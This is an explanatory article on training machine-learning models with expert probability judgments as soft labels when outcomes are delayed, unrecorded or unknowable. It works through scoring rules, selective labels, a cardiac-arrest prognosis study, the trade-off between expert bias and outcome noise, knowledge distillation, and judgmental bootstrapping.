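# Training AI on expert probability judgments when outcomes are missing or late

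## What it means to use a probability as a training label

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples, each paired with a label that gives the answer the model should learn to produce. Usually the label records a fact, such as whether a borrower defaulted or a biopsy found a tumour. For many questions, nobody has such a record because the answer will come too late or never. One substitute is to ask experts how likely each answer is and train on their probabilities. This practice draws on older methods for eliciting and scoring probability forecasts, which began in meteorology, and for learning from annotators (people who label data) who disagree.

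Suppose a doctor examines a comatose patient and estimates a 30% chance of recovery. The hospital may learn in a year whether the patient recovered, or it may never learn. A developer building a prognostic model already has the doctor's estimate, but whether it can replace the missing outcome as a training label depends on what the estimate measures.

### Labels, probabilities and scores

The realized outcome is what happens to the patient, recorded as 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. A resolved case is one whose realized outcome is known. A hard label gives one answer as certain, so this patient would get either a 1 or a 0. A soft label is a probability distribution over the answers, here 0.3 on recovery and 0.7 on no recovery. The doctor's 30% is an elicited probability, which is one that a person states when asked.

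The usual training loss for probabilities is cross-entropy. If the target is *t* and the model predicts *q*, the loss is

L(q) = −[t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q)].

When the doctor's target is 0.3, the loss is 0.765 for a prediction of 0.1, 0.693 for 0.5, and 0.611 for 0.3. Its derivative with respect to the prediction q, −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.3, so the loss is lowest there. The minimum is above zero because even a perfect model can't be certain whether a 30% event will happen.

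A single soft label of 0.3 gives the same average loss as ten hard labels from patients with identical records, three of whom recovered. In both cases, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.3. *Learning with Confidence* (De Vries and Thierens, 2024) gives a similar example: conveying the information in a soft label of 0.75 takes about four hard labels at the same point in the data, three of one class and one of the other. The model would also learn to predict 0.3 if three doctors gave one patient a 20%, 30% and 40% chance of recovery. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the best prediction is the mean of the targets, whatever process produced them.

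A single patient's outcome cannot show whether the doctor's 30% was right. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a clinician sees only whether the event occurred, although averages over groups of similar patients can be measured. Here, "true probability" therefore means the frequency of the outcome among all cases with the same available information.

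A probability depends on the information used to form it. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers a man named Sam who may die within twelve months. Grouping Sam with people of the same age, sex and smoking habits gives one frequency of death, adding diet and exercise gives another, and adding everything leaves a group containing only Sam. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid leaves the idea of an absolute individual risk unresolved, but shows that two forecasters who use the same information must converge in the long run if each one's forecasts match the observed frequencies in every subset of cases which that information can pick out. A doctor who has seen the brain scan and a doctor who has not can both be right when they state different probabilities for the same patient.

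Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the doctor is calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of recovery will recover. A forecaster can be calibrated overall without any skill at telling one day from another. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who ignores the weather and announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half the days.

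A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of stating the distribution P when the outcome follows Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P equals Q. The best-known example is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. The doctor's 0.3 scores 0.49 if the patient recovers and 0.09 if not, which averages to 0.21 if the true probability is 0.3. Hoessly shows that a perfect forecast of a true probability *q* scores q(1 − q) on average, and that an error of size *e* adds e². A doctor who said 50% about this patient would score 0.25 on average, only 0.04 worse, and it takes many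 resolved cases to detect a gap that small.

The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper too. On hard labels it equals cross-entropy, and minimizing it is maximum-likelihood estimation. The guarantee of a proper score applies only to the process that generates the training targets. A model trained on whether patients recovered moves toward the frequency of recovery, while one trained on doctors' stated probabilities moves toward the average statement, which may differ from that frequency.

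### Four meanings of "70%"

Suppose a training file shows 0.7 beside a patient's record. The number could be any of four quantities.

| What 0.7 stands for | How it could arise | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person's confidence | A doctor states 70% | Evidence that the doctor believed something else |
| Share of annotators | Seven of ten doctors choose "will recover" | A recount, or a larger sample of doctors |
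| Market price | A contract that pays $1 on recovery trades at 70 cents | The trading record |
| Frequency of the event | 70 of 100 patients with the same information recovered | More outcomes |

Dawid writes that, on the standard account of personal probability, a person's 40% describes the odds at which they would bet, given what they know. Two doctors can therefore give different probabilities for the same outcome without either misreporting.

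Vote shares look like average probabilities, but the two can differ. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) compares averaging the distributions that annotators state with counting their votes, which in effect assumes that every annotator puts all their probability on a single answer. Suppose ten doctors each believe that a patient has a 30% chance of recovery. Their average probability is 30%, but if they are asked to vote, all ten choose "will not recover" and the vote share for recovery is zero.

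People easily confuse these readings. In a street survey in five cities, some respondents in New York and Berlin thought a "30% chance of rain" meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005; recounted by Dawid). Meteorologists mean that rain follows in three of ten cases when conditions are like today's. The survey paper, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, traces the confusion to the form of the statement, which gives a probability for a single event without naming the class of events it belongs to. Researchers also confuse readings of a probability. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found that work on language models treats the same output sometimes as the chance that the model's answer is correct and sometimes as the share of people who would give that answer, and that common definitions of calibration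 fit both. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, a user cannot tell whether people disagree about the question or the model is unreliable on it.

A market price may not be usable directly as a probability label. On Polymarket, an online exchange for bets on future events, a token pays one dollar if its event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents can be read as a probability of 70%. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) summarizes a dispute among economists over whether prices match participants' mean belief. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz argued that they do; Charles Manski replied that they do so only under particular circumstances. Prices also do not always match how often events happen. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades. When they weighted every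 contract equally, buyers of tokens priced below 10 cents lost 6.3 cents per dollar, as one would expect if unlikely events happened less often than their prices imply. When they first grouped related contracts by event, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. The size and direction of any correction to the prices therefore depend on whether each contract or each event counts as one case.

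Outcomes measure only how often an event occurs. If each recovery counts as 1 and each death as 0, the average over enough comparable patients approaches the recovery rate. It does not approach a doctor's belief, a panel's vote share or a market price, unless one of those happens to equal the recovery rate. A label can therefore record an opinion exactly and still be wrong as a forecast. If exactly 70% of the world's neurologists would predict recovery for a certain kind of patient, then 0.7 is an accurate record of their opinion, but if 40% of such patients recover, it is 30 points too high as a forecast.

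### Four ways an outcome can be missing

The simplest problem is delay. It may take a year to learn what happens to the doctor's patient, and the outcome can then be used as a hard label. A developer who trains before the year is out will have some resolved cases, but they are not a fair sample because they come from patients who woke or died quickly. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had the same problem with their trading data, which end in late March 2026. A purchase from that month had at most a few weeks to resolve, so the returns they measured for recent purchases come from markets that resolved fast.

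Other outcomes have occurred, but only some were recorded. If a patient leaves hospital and misses the follow-up visit, for example, nobody records whether they recovered. When past decisions determined which cases have a label, the literature calls this problem selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds instances in diagnostic testing, hiring, child-welfare assessment and credit. Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so tested patients differ from untested ones, and a model fitted only to tested patients can give misleading predictions for everyone else. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision.

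Sometimes the decision prevents the outcome from ever occurring. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A defendant detained before trial cannot miss the court date, so the data cannot show whether that defendant would have appeared. Most writers also class this as selective labels, but it differs from the missed follow-up because no later check can supply the label, whereas someone could still examine the discharged patient.

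The doctor's patient may well be such a case. When doctors expect no recovery after cardiac arrest, families often agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines 2,676 comatose patients at one American hospital. The records show whether 1,026 of them recovered. Doctors withdrew treatment from the other 1,650, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. Biomedical researchers commonly assume that those decisions were correct and label these patients 0, for no recovery. Schoeffer and colleagues compared this approach with using three experts' probabilities for each patient as soft labels. A model trained on the zeros gave 52% of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn a 1% or lower chance of recovery, while a model trained on every expert's estimate gave 6.7% of them a chance that low. Clinicians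 often use this 1% threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment. The researchers use the term "label indeterminacy" for situations like this, where the labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in rests on assumptions that nobody can verify.

Finally, some questions may have no factual answer. People can have all the information and still disagree about whether a message is polite or which of two long answers is better. Some researchers treat the spread of human answers to such questions as the truth a model should learn. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the example of an ambiguous photograph that three annotators call a cat and two call a dog. In their view, the 3–2 split is the correct label, and a majority vote discards it. A later version of the paper, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), also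 describes the split as a far better estimate of the label probabilities than any one vote. This claim is easier to defend, since an estimate can be improved. Baan and colleagues raise two problems with treating the split as the correct label. Careless annotators add spread that a model should not learn, and a single distribution can hide groups that each answer consistently but disagree with one another.

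The argument does not apply to the patient. Recovery has a definition, and patients of a given kind recover at some rate under continued treatment, even if no hospital can observe it. When doctors disagree about that rate, at least some of them are wrong.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose five doctors with the same information estimate a patient's chance of recovery at 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. Their average is 30%, but 45% of similar patients recover. The scatter around 30% is random error, which varies from case to case or expert to expert and averages out over many judgments. The 15-point gap between 30% and 45% is systematic error, or bias, which experts share or repeat, so collecting more judgments does not remove it.

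If *n* judgments share a bias *b* and have independent random errors with standard deviation *s*, their average has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. With a bias of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected squared error is 0.0325 for one doctor and 0.0229 for the average of twenty-five. Adding more doctors cannot reduce it below 0.0225. Because cross-entropy trains a model to predict the mean of its targets, a model trained on these doctors' judgments will consistently predict 30% for patients who recover 45% of the time.

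Whether an expert's error averages out depends on who else gives an opinion. A model trained only on the judgments of a doctor who is more pessimistic than other doctors will learn that pessimism. In a large and varied panel, more optimistic doctors can offset it, but errors that the members share, because they had similar training or the same misleading experience, will remain.

The cardiac-arrest labels came from a panel of 38 specialists. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked them to estimate the chance that each of 1,431 patients would have recovered with continued treatment. The specialists used a seven-level scale running from 0% to above 50%. Experts reviewing the same patient differed by two levels or more in 45.7% of cases. When the same experts reviewed 34 of the cases again at least a year later, the median change was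 zero levels. Individual judgments were therefore fairly stable, and most of the variation was between experts, where averaging can help.

Shared error is harder to detect. Clinicians learn prognosis from what happens to their patients, and a patient who dies after treatment stops appears to confirm the pessimism that led to stopping it. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that their experts learned without the feedback that would correct this error, and that the experts knew these patients had died. Specialists at the hospital that had treated the patients gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders did. This could be because the specialists there tend to be pessimistic, or because the outsiders didn't know the hospital. Neither the repeat ratings nor the agreement among experts can show whether the experts share a bias, because those who do would still agree with one another and with their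 own earlier ratings.

The study checked the experts' estimates against known outcomes once, by including 30 patients who had recovered without telling the experts how those cases ended. The experts' median answer for these patients was above 50%, and the most pessimistic was between 25% and 50%, so the panel could recognize a patient with good prospects. But because every patient in the check had recovered, it can't show whether patients rated at 5% would recover 5% of the time. This matters because the median estimate for the patients who died was below 1%.

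## Choosing between judgments, outcomes and a mixture

When there are few cases, expert judgments can be better training labels than outcomes, even if the experts are biased. Outcomes are right on average, but a handful of them gives only a rough estimate of how often an event happens, and experts with a modest bias may come closer. As cases accumulate, the average outcome approaches the true probability, but the experts' bias remains in the average judgment. Outcomes are therefore the better target beyond some number of cases.

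### The break-even point

Suppose a hospital has *n* similar patients, each with the same true probability *p* of recovery. A single outcome is 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p), so the average of *n* outcomes has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. Now suppose that a different expert judges each patient, and that the experts share a bias *b* and have independent random errors of variance s². Their average judgment has the expected squared error given earlier, b² + s²/n. The two errors are equal when

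n = (p(1 − p) − s²) / b².

With fewer cases than this, the judgments give the better estimate. With more, the outcomes do.

If patients have a 10% chance of recovering and experts' judgments average 15%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then p = 0.10, b = 0.05 and s² = 0.01, and the break-even point is 0.08/0.0025 = 32 patients. At that point, the estimate from judgments and the estimate from outcomes each have an expected squared error of 0.0028, a typical miss of about 5 percentage points. The expected squared error from judgments is a third of that from outcomes with 8 patients (0.0038 against 0.0113), and nine times as large with 320 (0.0025 against 0.0003).

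The answer is very sensitive to the bias, because the formula squares it. Keeping everything else in the example the same gives:

| Shared bias | Cases at which outcomes overtake judgments |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 800 |
| 2 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 32 |
| 10 points | 8 |

A developer who does not know whether the experts are biased by 2 points or by 10 therefore cannot tell whether 50 outcomes are more useful than 50 judgments. Only resolved cases can measure the bias directly. If there is no bias, outcomes never become more useful than the same number of judgments, as long as a judgment's random error has a smaller variance than an outcome. If the error's variance is larger, outcomes are better from the first case.

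For rare events, the break-even point is better measured in occurrences of the event than in cases. In the example, the bias is half the true probability, and the standard deviation equals the true probability. If experts' errors keep those proportions as the event gets rarer, the formula becomes 4(1 − 2p)/p, which gives 392 cases for an event with a 1% chance and 3,992 for one with a 0.1% chance. In the example and at both of these probabilities, the break-even point comes after three or four occurrences. Judgments are therefore most useful where a large dataset contains very few positive cases.

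The formula also assumes that random errors differ from case to case. If one expert labels every patient, and the random error is that expert's personal optimism or pessimism, the error doesn't average out. The expected squared error of the judgments is then b² + s², or 0.0125, however many patients the expert judges, and outcomes have the smaller expected error after about 7 patients instead of 32. If five experts divide the patients equally, the break-even point is 20 patients. The cardiac-arrest data are closer to this pattern of personal error. Elmer and colleagues found that experts mostly agreed with their own earlier ratings and differed from one another.

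### Mixing the two

Near the break-even point, combining judgments and outcomes works better than using either alone. If the errors of the two estimates are independent, the expected squared error of their simple average is a quarter of the sum of their expected squared errors. At 32 patients, where the two errors are equal, averaging halves the error from 0.0028 to 0.0014. The average is more accurate than either estimate as long as neither has more than three times the error of the other, which in this example is between 8 and 104 patients. At 320 patients, the average has two and a half times the error of the outcomes alone.

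The best mixture weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its expected squared error. In the example, judgments should get 75% of the weight with 8 patients, 50% with 32 and 10% with 320. With 320 patients, the best mixture has only 10% less error than outcomes alone.

The errors in judgments and outcomes are not always independent. The experts in the cardiac-arrest study knew that the patients had died, and knowing how a case ended may shift an expert's estimate toward that outcome. The judgment then shares part of the outcome's error, so mixing the two helps less.

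Machine learning has a standard way of training on such a mixture, from work on knowledge distillation. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. The mathematics is the same if the teacher is a panel of doctors. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the usual loss as the cross-entropy on the outcome plus λ times a penalty for departing from the teacher's probability. For patients with identical records, this loss is lowest at

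(average outcome + λ × average judgment) / (1 + λ),

so λ = 1 is an equal mixture. The weights above correspond to λ = p(1 − p)/(nb² + s²). If the experts are unbiased, this value is the same for any number of cases (9 in the example). If they are biased, it falls toward zero as cases accumulate. A developer who fixes λ once and keeps adding data is in effect assuming that the experts have no bias.

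Fang and colleagues interpret the teacher's probabilities as a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing the data, and a biased teacher as a misspecified prior. A prior normally matters less as data accumulate, but this one keeps the same weight because each new case adds a teacher's prediction along with an outcome. With λ = 1 and a bias of 5 points, the model remains 2.5 points off however many patients it sees. *PCoreSet* (2025) contains the same result for image classifiers, where the student's predictions centre on a weighted average of the hard label and the teacher's biased prediction. Mixing reduces the inherited bias but does not remove it, and the bias that remains is proportional to the teacher's weight. Fang and colleagues recommend letting λ vary from case to case, with more weight on the teacher where it is reliable. For an expert panel, that could mean relying on judgments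 for kinds of patients with few recorded outcomes and on outcomes for the rest.

### From one probability to a whole model

The break-even formula covers one group of identical cases, but a model has to estimate probabilities for many kinds of cases. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, prove the corresponding result for a whole model. They assume an ideal teacher who supplies the true probability for every case. They show that the average training loss of any fixed model has the same expected value with these labels as with outcomes, but varies less from one sample to the next. The variances are equal only if the model's loss is the same for every outcome that could occur, as it is when the outcome is certain.

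For example, suppose a model predicts 10% for a patient whose true probability of recovery is 10%. With the outcome as the label, the loss is 2.30 if the patient recovers and 0.11 if not. With the true probability as the label, it is 0.33 every time. The average loss still depends on which patients are in the sample, but no longer on whether each one happens to recover. Training with a less noisy loss produces a better model, especially when there are few cases. Menon and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data whose true probabilities they knew. When the sample was small, logistic regression was clearly more accurate if trained on those probabilities than if trained on outcomes. The gap narrowed as the sample grew toward 500 cases.

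Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. Write R for a model's true expected loss, R̃ for its average loss on *N* cases labelled by the teacher, p* for the true probabilities and pₜ for the teacher's. Menon and colleagues prove that

E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ V/N + C · (E‖pₜ − p*‖)²,

where V is the variance of the teacher-weighted loss across cases and C is a constant. The first term shrinks as cases are added, while the second stays. They then split the second term into the teacher's squared bias and the teacher's variance. Neither part is divided by *N*, since one teacher labels every case and its quirks run through all of them, as one doctor's would.

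An earlier version of the paper, *Why distillation helps* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), discusses how much bias a developer can accept in teacher labels. The labels should help when they introduce less error than the student would make by learning from the limited outcomes available. The student's error depends on its complexity and the number of cases, so a flexible model needs more outcomes before it can do without the teacher. The paper's bound can't be used to calculate a break-even number because it gives only a maximum for the error, and Menon and colleagues warn that it may be loose.

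Recent theoretical papers differ on what a student gains from an unbiased teacher. *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) studies a teacher that has access to more features than the student and gives the correct probability given those features. The student reaches the same solution whether it learns from this teacher or from outcomes, but it learns more efficiently from the teacher. This advantage is greatest when outcomes are very uncertain and disappears when they are nearly determined. Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation speeds up training but does not improve the final model. Their disagreement with Menon and colleagues is smaller than this conclusion suggests, because every training step in their first setting uses a new case, so fewer steps also mean fewer cases. In their second setting, the dataset is fixed and the teacher has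 learned from the same outcomes as the student, so it has no extra information about what the student's final solution should be. An expert may have such information, because experts have experience from outside the dataset.

The result also suggests that a doctor who has seen a brain scan can label cases for a model that doesn't receive the scan as input. If the doctor's probabilities are correct given the scan, the model learns their average over patients with the same inputs, which is the correct probability given those inputs.

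Other work on biased teachers also separates noise from bias. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student can outperform a model trained on the original data because the teacher filters out noise in the labels, but that a student trained to imitate a teacher also learns the teacher's systematic errors. It proposes a training method to reduce this effect. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) recommends using Bayesian models as teachers because they account for uncertainty about their own parameters and so tend to be better calibrated. It reports that they produce more accurate students.

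### Why the most accurate teacher need not be the best

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the most likely answer is correct, is a poor measure of the quality of a teacher's probabilities. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of patient recover, and one doctor gives each of them a 30% chance of recovery while another gives each a 2% chance. Both doctors are predicting "will not recover", so both are right about 70% of the patients, but a model trained on the second doctor's labels will learn a probability 28 points too low.

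Menon and colleagues built a set of artificial teachers to isolate this effect. All had the same accuracy, but most had probabilities stretched toward 0 and 1 or squeezed toward the middle. The teacher with undistorted probabilities produced the best student. They found a similar pattern with real images when they used neural networks of increasing depth to teach a small 8-layer network. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities had worse logarithmic scores and calibration on new images. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

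In another case, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, compared two teachers, one of them trained with label smoothing, which mixes every hard label with a small equal probability for all classes. The smoothed teacher was more accurate (76.6% against 75.6%), but at one typical setting its student reached only 74.5%, compared with 75.1% for the other teacher's student. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to images on which the soft label mainly reduces variance but adds bias. The smoothed teacher produced about 24,500 of these, and the other about 17,400. Removing all such images also made the student worse, while giving them less weight made it better. They measure bias as the distance from the hard label, which makes sense for photographs with one right answer, but would count a correct label of 0.3 as biased for a patient with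 a 30% chance of recovery.

Label smoothing mixes outcomes with a judgment, but the judgment is the same for every case and contains no information. With two classes and 10% of the weight on a uniform distribution, smoothing turns a true frequency of 10% into an average target of 14%. It also makes the targets vary less, so in this example it reduces the expected squared error when there are ten or fewer similar cases and increases it when there are more.

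These results affect the choice of experts. A diagnostician who is usually right may still give poor probabilities, and a developer can detect this only by scoring the probabilities. Menon and colleagues suggest checking a teacher's probabilities against held-out outcomes, using the logarithmic score, squared error or calibration error. They add that a teacher's labels should mainly express how uncertain the outcome is, not how unsure the teacher is. A doctor who gives a 50% chance of recovery from an unfamiliar condition may only mean that they don't know, but the model will learn 50% as the recovery rate.

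### The right answer with the wrong probability

Some theorems on biased labels look more encouraging than they are for forecasting. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, ask whether labels that are far from the truth can still train a good classifier. They ignore the exact probabilities and look only at which *k* classes the soft label ranks highest. Two quantities then describe the labels:

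- The unreliability degree, Δ, is the probability that the true class is missing from the top *k*.
- The ambiguity degree, γ, is the highest probability with which any particular wrong class appears in the top *k*.

A larger *k* lowers Δ and raises γ. The first theorem is that if γ < 1 − Δ/(1 − Δ), the best possible classifier also minimizes the training objective that Yuan and colleagues define on these top-*k* sets. The second is that if Δ + γ < 1, a learner with enough cases will, with high probability, have an error rate below any chosen level. This condition means the true class is in the top *k* more often than any given wrong class, so over many cases the learner can tell which class appears most often. The formula for how many cases are enough is unusable as printed because it requires the logarithm of a negative number when labels are fairly reliable, such as when Δ = γ = 0.1.

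To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues trained teachers to keep the true class among the top *k* but out of first place, and to fill the other places at random. The resulting labels ranked the true class first less than 30% of the time, yet students trained on them classified images adequately. Unlike plain cross-entropy, the students' training procedure replaced the soft labels with the student's own predictions after each pass through the data, which let the student gradually settle on one class.

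With plain cross-entropy, the student would have learned the average of the labels. Suppose the labels for photographs of birds put 35% on "bird" and spread the other 65% at random over nine wrong classes. The average label is then 35% for "bird" and about 7% for each of the others. A student that learns this average will classify every bird correctly, but will give "bird" a probability of only 35% when the photograph certainly shows one.

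The guarantee therefore covers only which class ranks first, not its probability. That is enough for someone sorting photographs, but not for a doctor using the 1% threshold for continuing life support. Estimates of a 0.5% and a 10% chance of recovery both rank "will not recover" first, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The theorems also require that a case's features determine its class. If two patients have identical records and only one recovers, the experts' top answer is wrong for one of them every time, so γ reaches 1 and neither condition holds. Yuan and colleagues' results are reassuring for classification tasks with definite answers, but they do not support training a forecaster on biased probabilities.

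### Sample size and class imbalance in experiments

De Vries and Thierens used a simulation to test how the value of soft labels depends on the amount of data. Each case is a point drawn from one of two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and the task is to estimate the centre of one cluster. They varied the sample from 4 to 10,000 points and that cluster's share of the points from 1% to 50%. Exact soft labels gave better estimates than hard labels at every sample size. The advantage was largest when the cluster was rare, and it shrank toward zero as the sample grew.

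They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and left the hard labels clean. Soft labels still did better in small samples, but the two were about level at roughly 50 points, and hard labels did better beyond that. The advantage of hard labels was larger for rarer clusters, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The break-even formula helps to explain this. At a true probability of 1%, the noise has a variance of 0.01, slightly more than the outcome's own variance of 0.0099, so the judgment no longer has an advantage over the outcome. The noise also introduced a bias, because De Vries and Thierens set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. As a result, labels for points with a true probability of 1% average about 4.5%. People's judgments can be biased in the same way, since someone who is unsure about a very rare event can overestimate its probability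 by a lot but underestimate it only a little.

For a more realistic test, they used 17 public datasets on subjects such as credit, diabetes and wine quality. Real datasets rarely include true probabilities, so they fitted a model to each one, treated its predictions as the truth, and then hid some of the features. For each case, they filled in the hidden features 1,000 times with values drawn from their estimated distribution and ran the model on each version. The share of versions that gave each answer became the soft label. With exact labels, combinations of several models trained on soft labels significantly outperformed similar combinations trained on the most likely class for three of the four model types tested.

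De Vries and Thierens also distorted the labels in four ways that psychologists have observed in people: too high, too low, too extreme and too moderate. At the strongest setting, the "too high" distortion turns 10% into 19% and 50% into 80%. The soft-label combinations still had the highest AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, and none of the four distortions reverses the order of two probabilities. A model can therefore learn much of the bias without losing AUC. When De Vries and Thierens measured the distance from the true probabilities, soft labels still did better on the more uncertain datasets, but the two approaches were about even on the less uncertain ones.

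Their one test with real experts used 717 urine cultures from hospital patients. Medical professionals had judged whether each patient had a urinary tract infection and stated their confidence. Models trained on the confidence scores predicted the experts' yes-or-no answers about as well as models trained on those answers, and their predictions were much closer to the experts' stated confidence. Training on confidence scores showed no clear advantage with less data, perhaps because even 5% of the cases was enough to separate the classes fairly well. The only labels for testing came from the same experts, so the experiment shows that confidence scores help a model imitate experts' confidence, but not whether patients given a 70% chance of infection were infected 70% of the time.

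### Keeping, sampling or rounding the probability

A developer who has decided to use judgments may find that the training software accepts only hard labels. One option is to draw each label at random, so that a case with a probability of 10% gets a 1 one time in ten. Another is to record the most likely answer, which makes every such case a 0. Carpenter (2023), in *Training a classifier with a probabilistic data set*, compared both with training on the probability itself. He simulated 1,024 cases with 32 predictors and known probabilities, fitted a logistic regression to each type of label, and repeated this 32 times. He also tried converting the probabilities to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitting an ordinary linear regression to those. The averages for his Bayesian version were:

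| Training target | Squared error in the coefficients | Logarithmic score on new cases (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds of the probability | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Probability | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Label drawn at random | 4.9 | 0.26 |
| Most likely label | 15.1 | 0.29 |

A label drawn at random using the expert's probability has the right average and adds only random error, which more cases can make up for. Rounding to the most likely answer adds a systematic error, because it turns every 10% into 0 and every 60% into 1. More cases then only push the model's predictions closer to 0 or 1. Majority voting among annotators adds the same kind of error, and Carpenter advises against both.

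The methods differ much less in their predictions than in their coefficients. Most of the simulated cases have probabilities near 0 or 1, where rounding changes little. Rounding would do more harm to a model whose cases lie mostly between 10% and 40%, because it would turn all of them into zeros and leave the model nothing to learn from.

Carpenter used exact probabilities except in one test, where he added random noise to the log odds and the coefficient error rose only from 1.2 to 1.5. He did not test biased probabilities. The log-odds method also can't directly use answers of 0% or 100% from human experts, because the log odds of those answers are infinite. A developer must first replace them with less extreme values, and the choice of values can strongly affect the fit. Replacing 0% with 1% gives log odds of −4.6, while replacing it with 0.1% gives −6.9.

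## What a model of the experts copies and what it averages away

A model trained on an expert's judgments can predict outcomes better than the expert does. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s under the name judgmental bootstrapping, which means fitting a simple formula to an expert's judgments and using it in the expert's place. It is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, a resampling method. Most of these studies used cases with known outcomes but did not use the outcomes to fit the formula. The results therefore show how much a model improves on its expert and how far it falls short of a model trained on outcomes.

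*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) traces the idea of modeling experts' judgments to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace about experts who had rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another. A formula fitted to their ratings matched the ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

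### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is the best-known test. It used the personality profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a psychiatric questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, which served as the outcome. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, who saw only the profiles, rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

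Goldberg fitted a linear regression for each psychologist that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. He then measured how strongly the ratings and the models' predictions each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
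| Model of the 29 psychologists' mean rating | 0.33 |
| Mean rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The models were more accurate than 25 of the 29 psychologists. When Goldberg fitted them to only a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 79% of comparisons. He attributes this to clinicians getting bored, tired and distracted, and so rating identical profiles differently on different days. Fitting a regression to their ratings averages out these lapses but adds no information about psychosis. The average model beat the average psychologist by 0.03 but fell short of the regression fitted to the diagnoses by 0.15.

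Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists improved accuracy more than modelling one psychologist did, and modelling the average brought no further gain. Both methods remove random error, so using one leaves little for the other to remove. Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best psychologist without using diagnoses, but how closely a linear model fitted a psychologist's ratings was unrelated to that psychologist's accuracy.

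### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained these results with an equation from earlier work on the "lens model" of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judge the world through cues, such as test scores or symptoms. It compares two linear regressions on the same cues. One predicts the expert's judgments and the other predicts the outcomes. The correlation *r* between judgments and outcomes is then

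r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and their regression's predictions. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and their regression's predictions. Researchers usually call it consistency, although an expert who follows a nonlinear rule perfectly will also have an Rₛ below 1.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It equals 1 if the expert weights the cues in the right proportions.
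- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts that the regressions fail to predict. It is positive if the expert has useful knowledge that the linear model misses.

The equation follows because regression residuals are uncorrelated with every cue. The covariance of judgments and outcomes is therefore the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two residuals. If judgments and outcomes each have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have standard deviations Rₛ and Rₑ, and the residuals have standard deviations √(1 − Rₛ²) and √(1 − Rₑ²). Each covariance is the product of the two standard deviations and their variables' correlation, which gives the equation's two terms.

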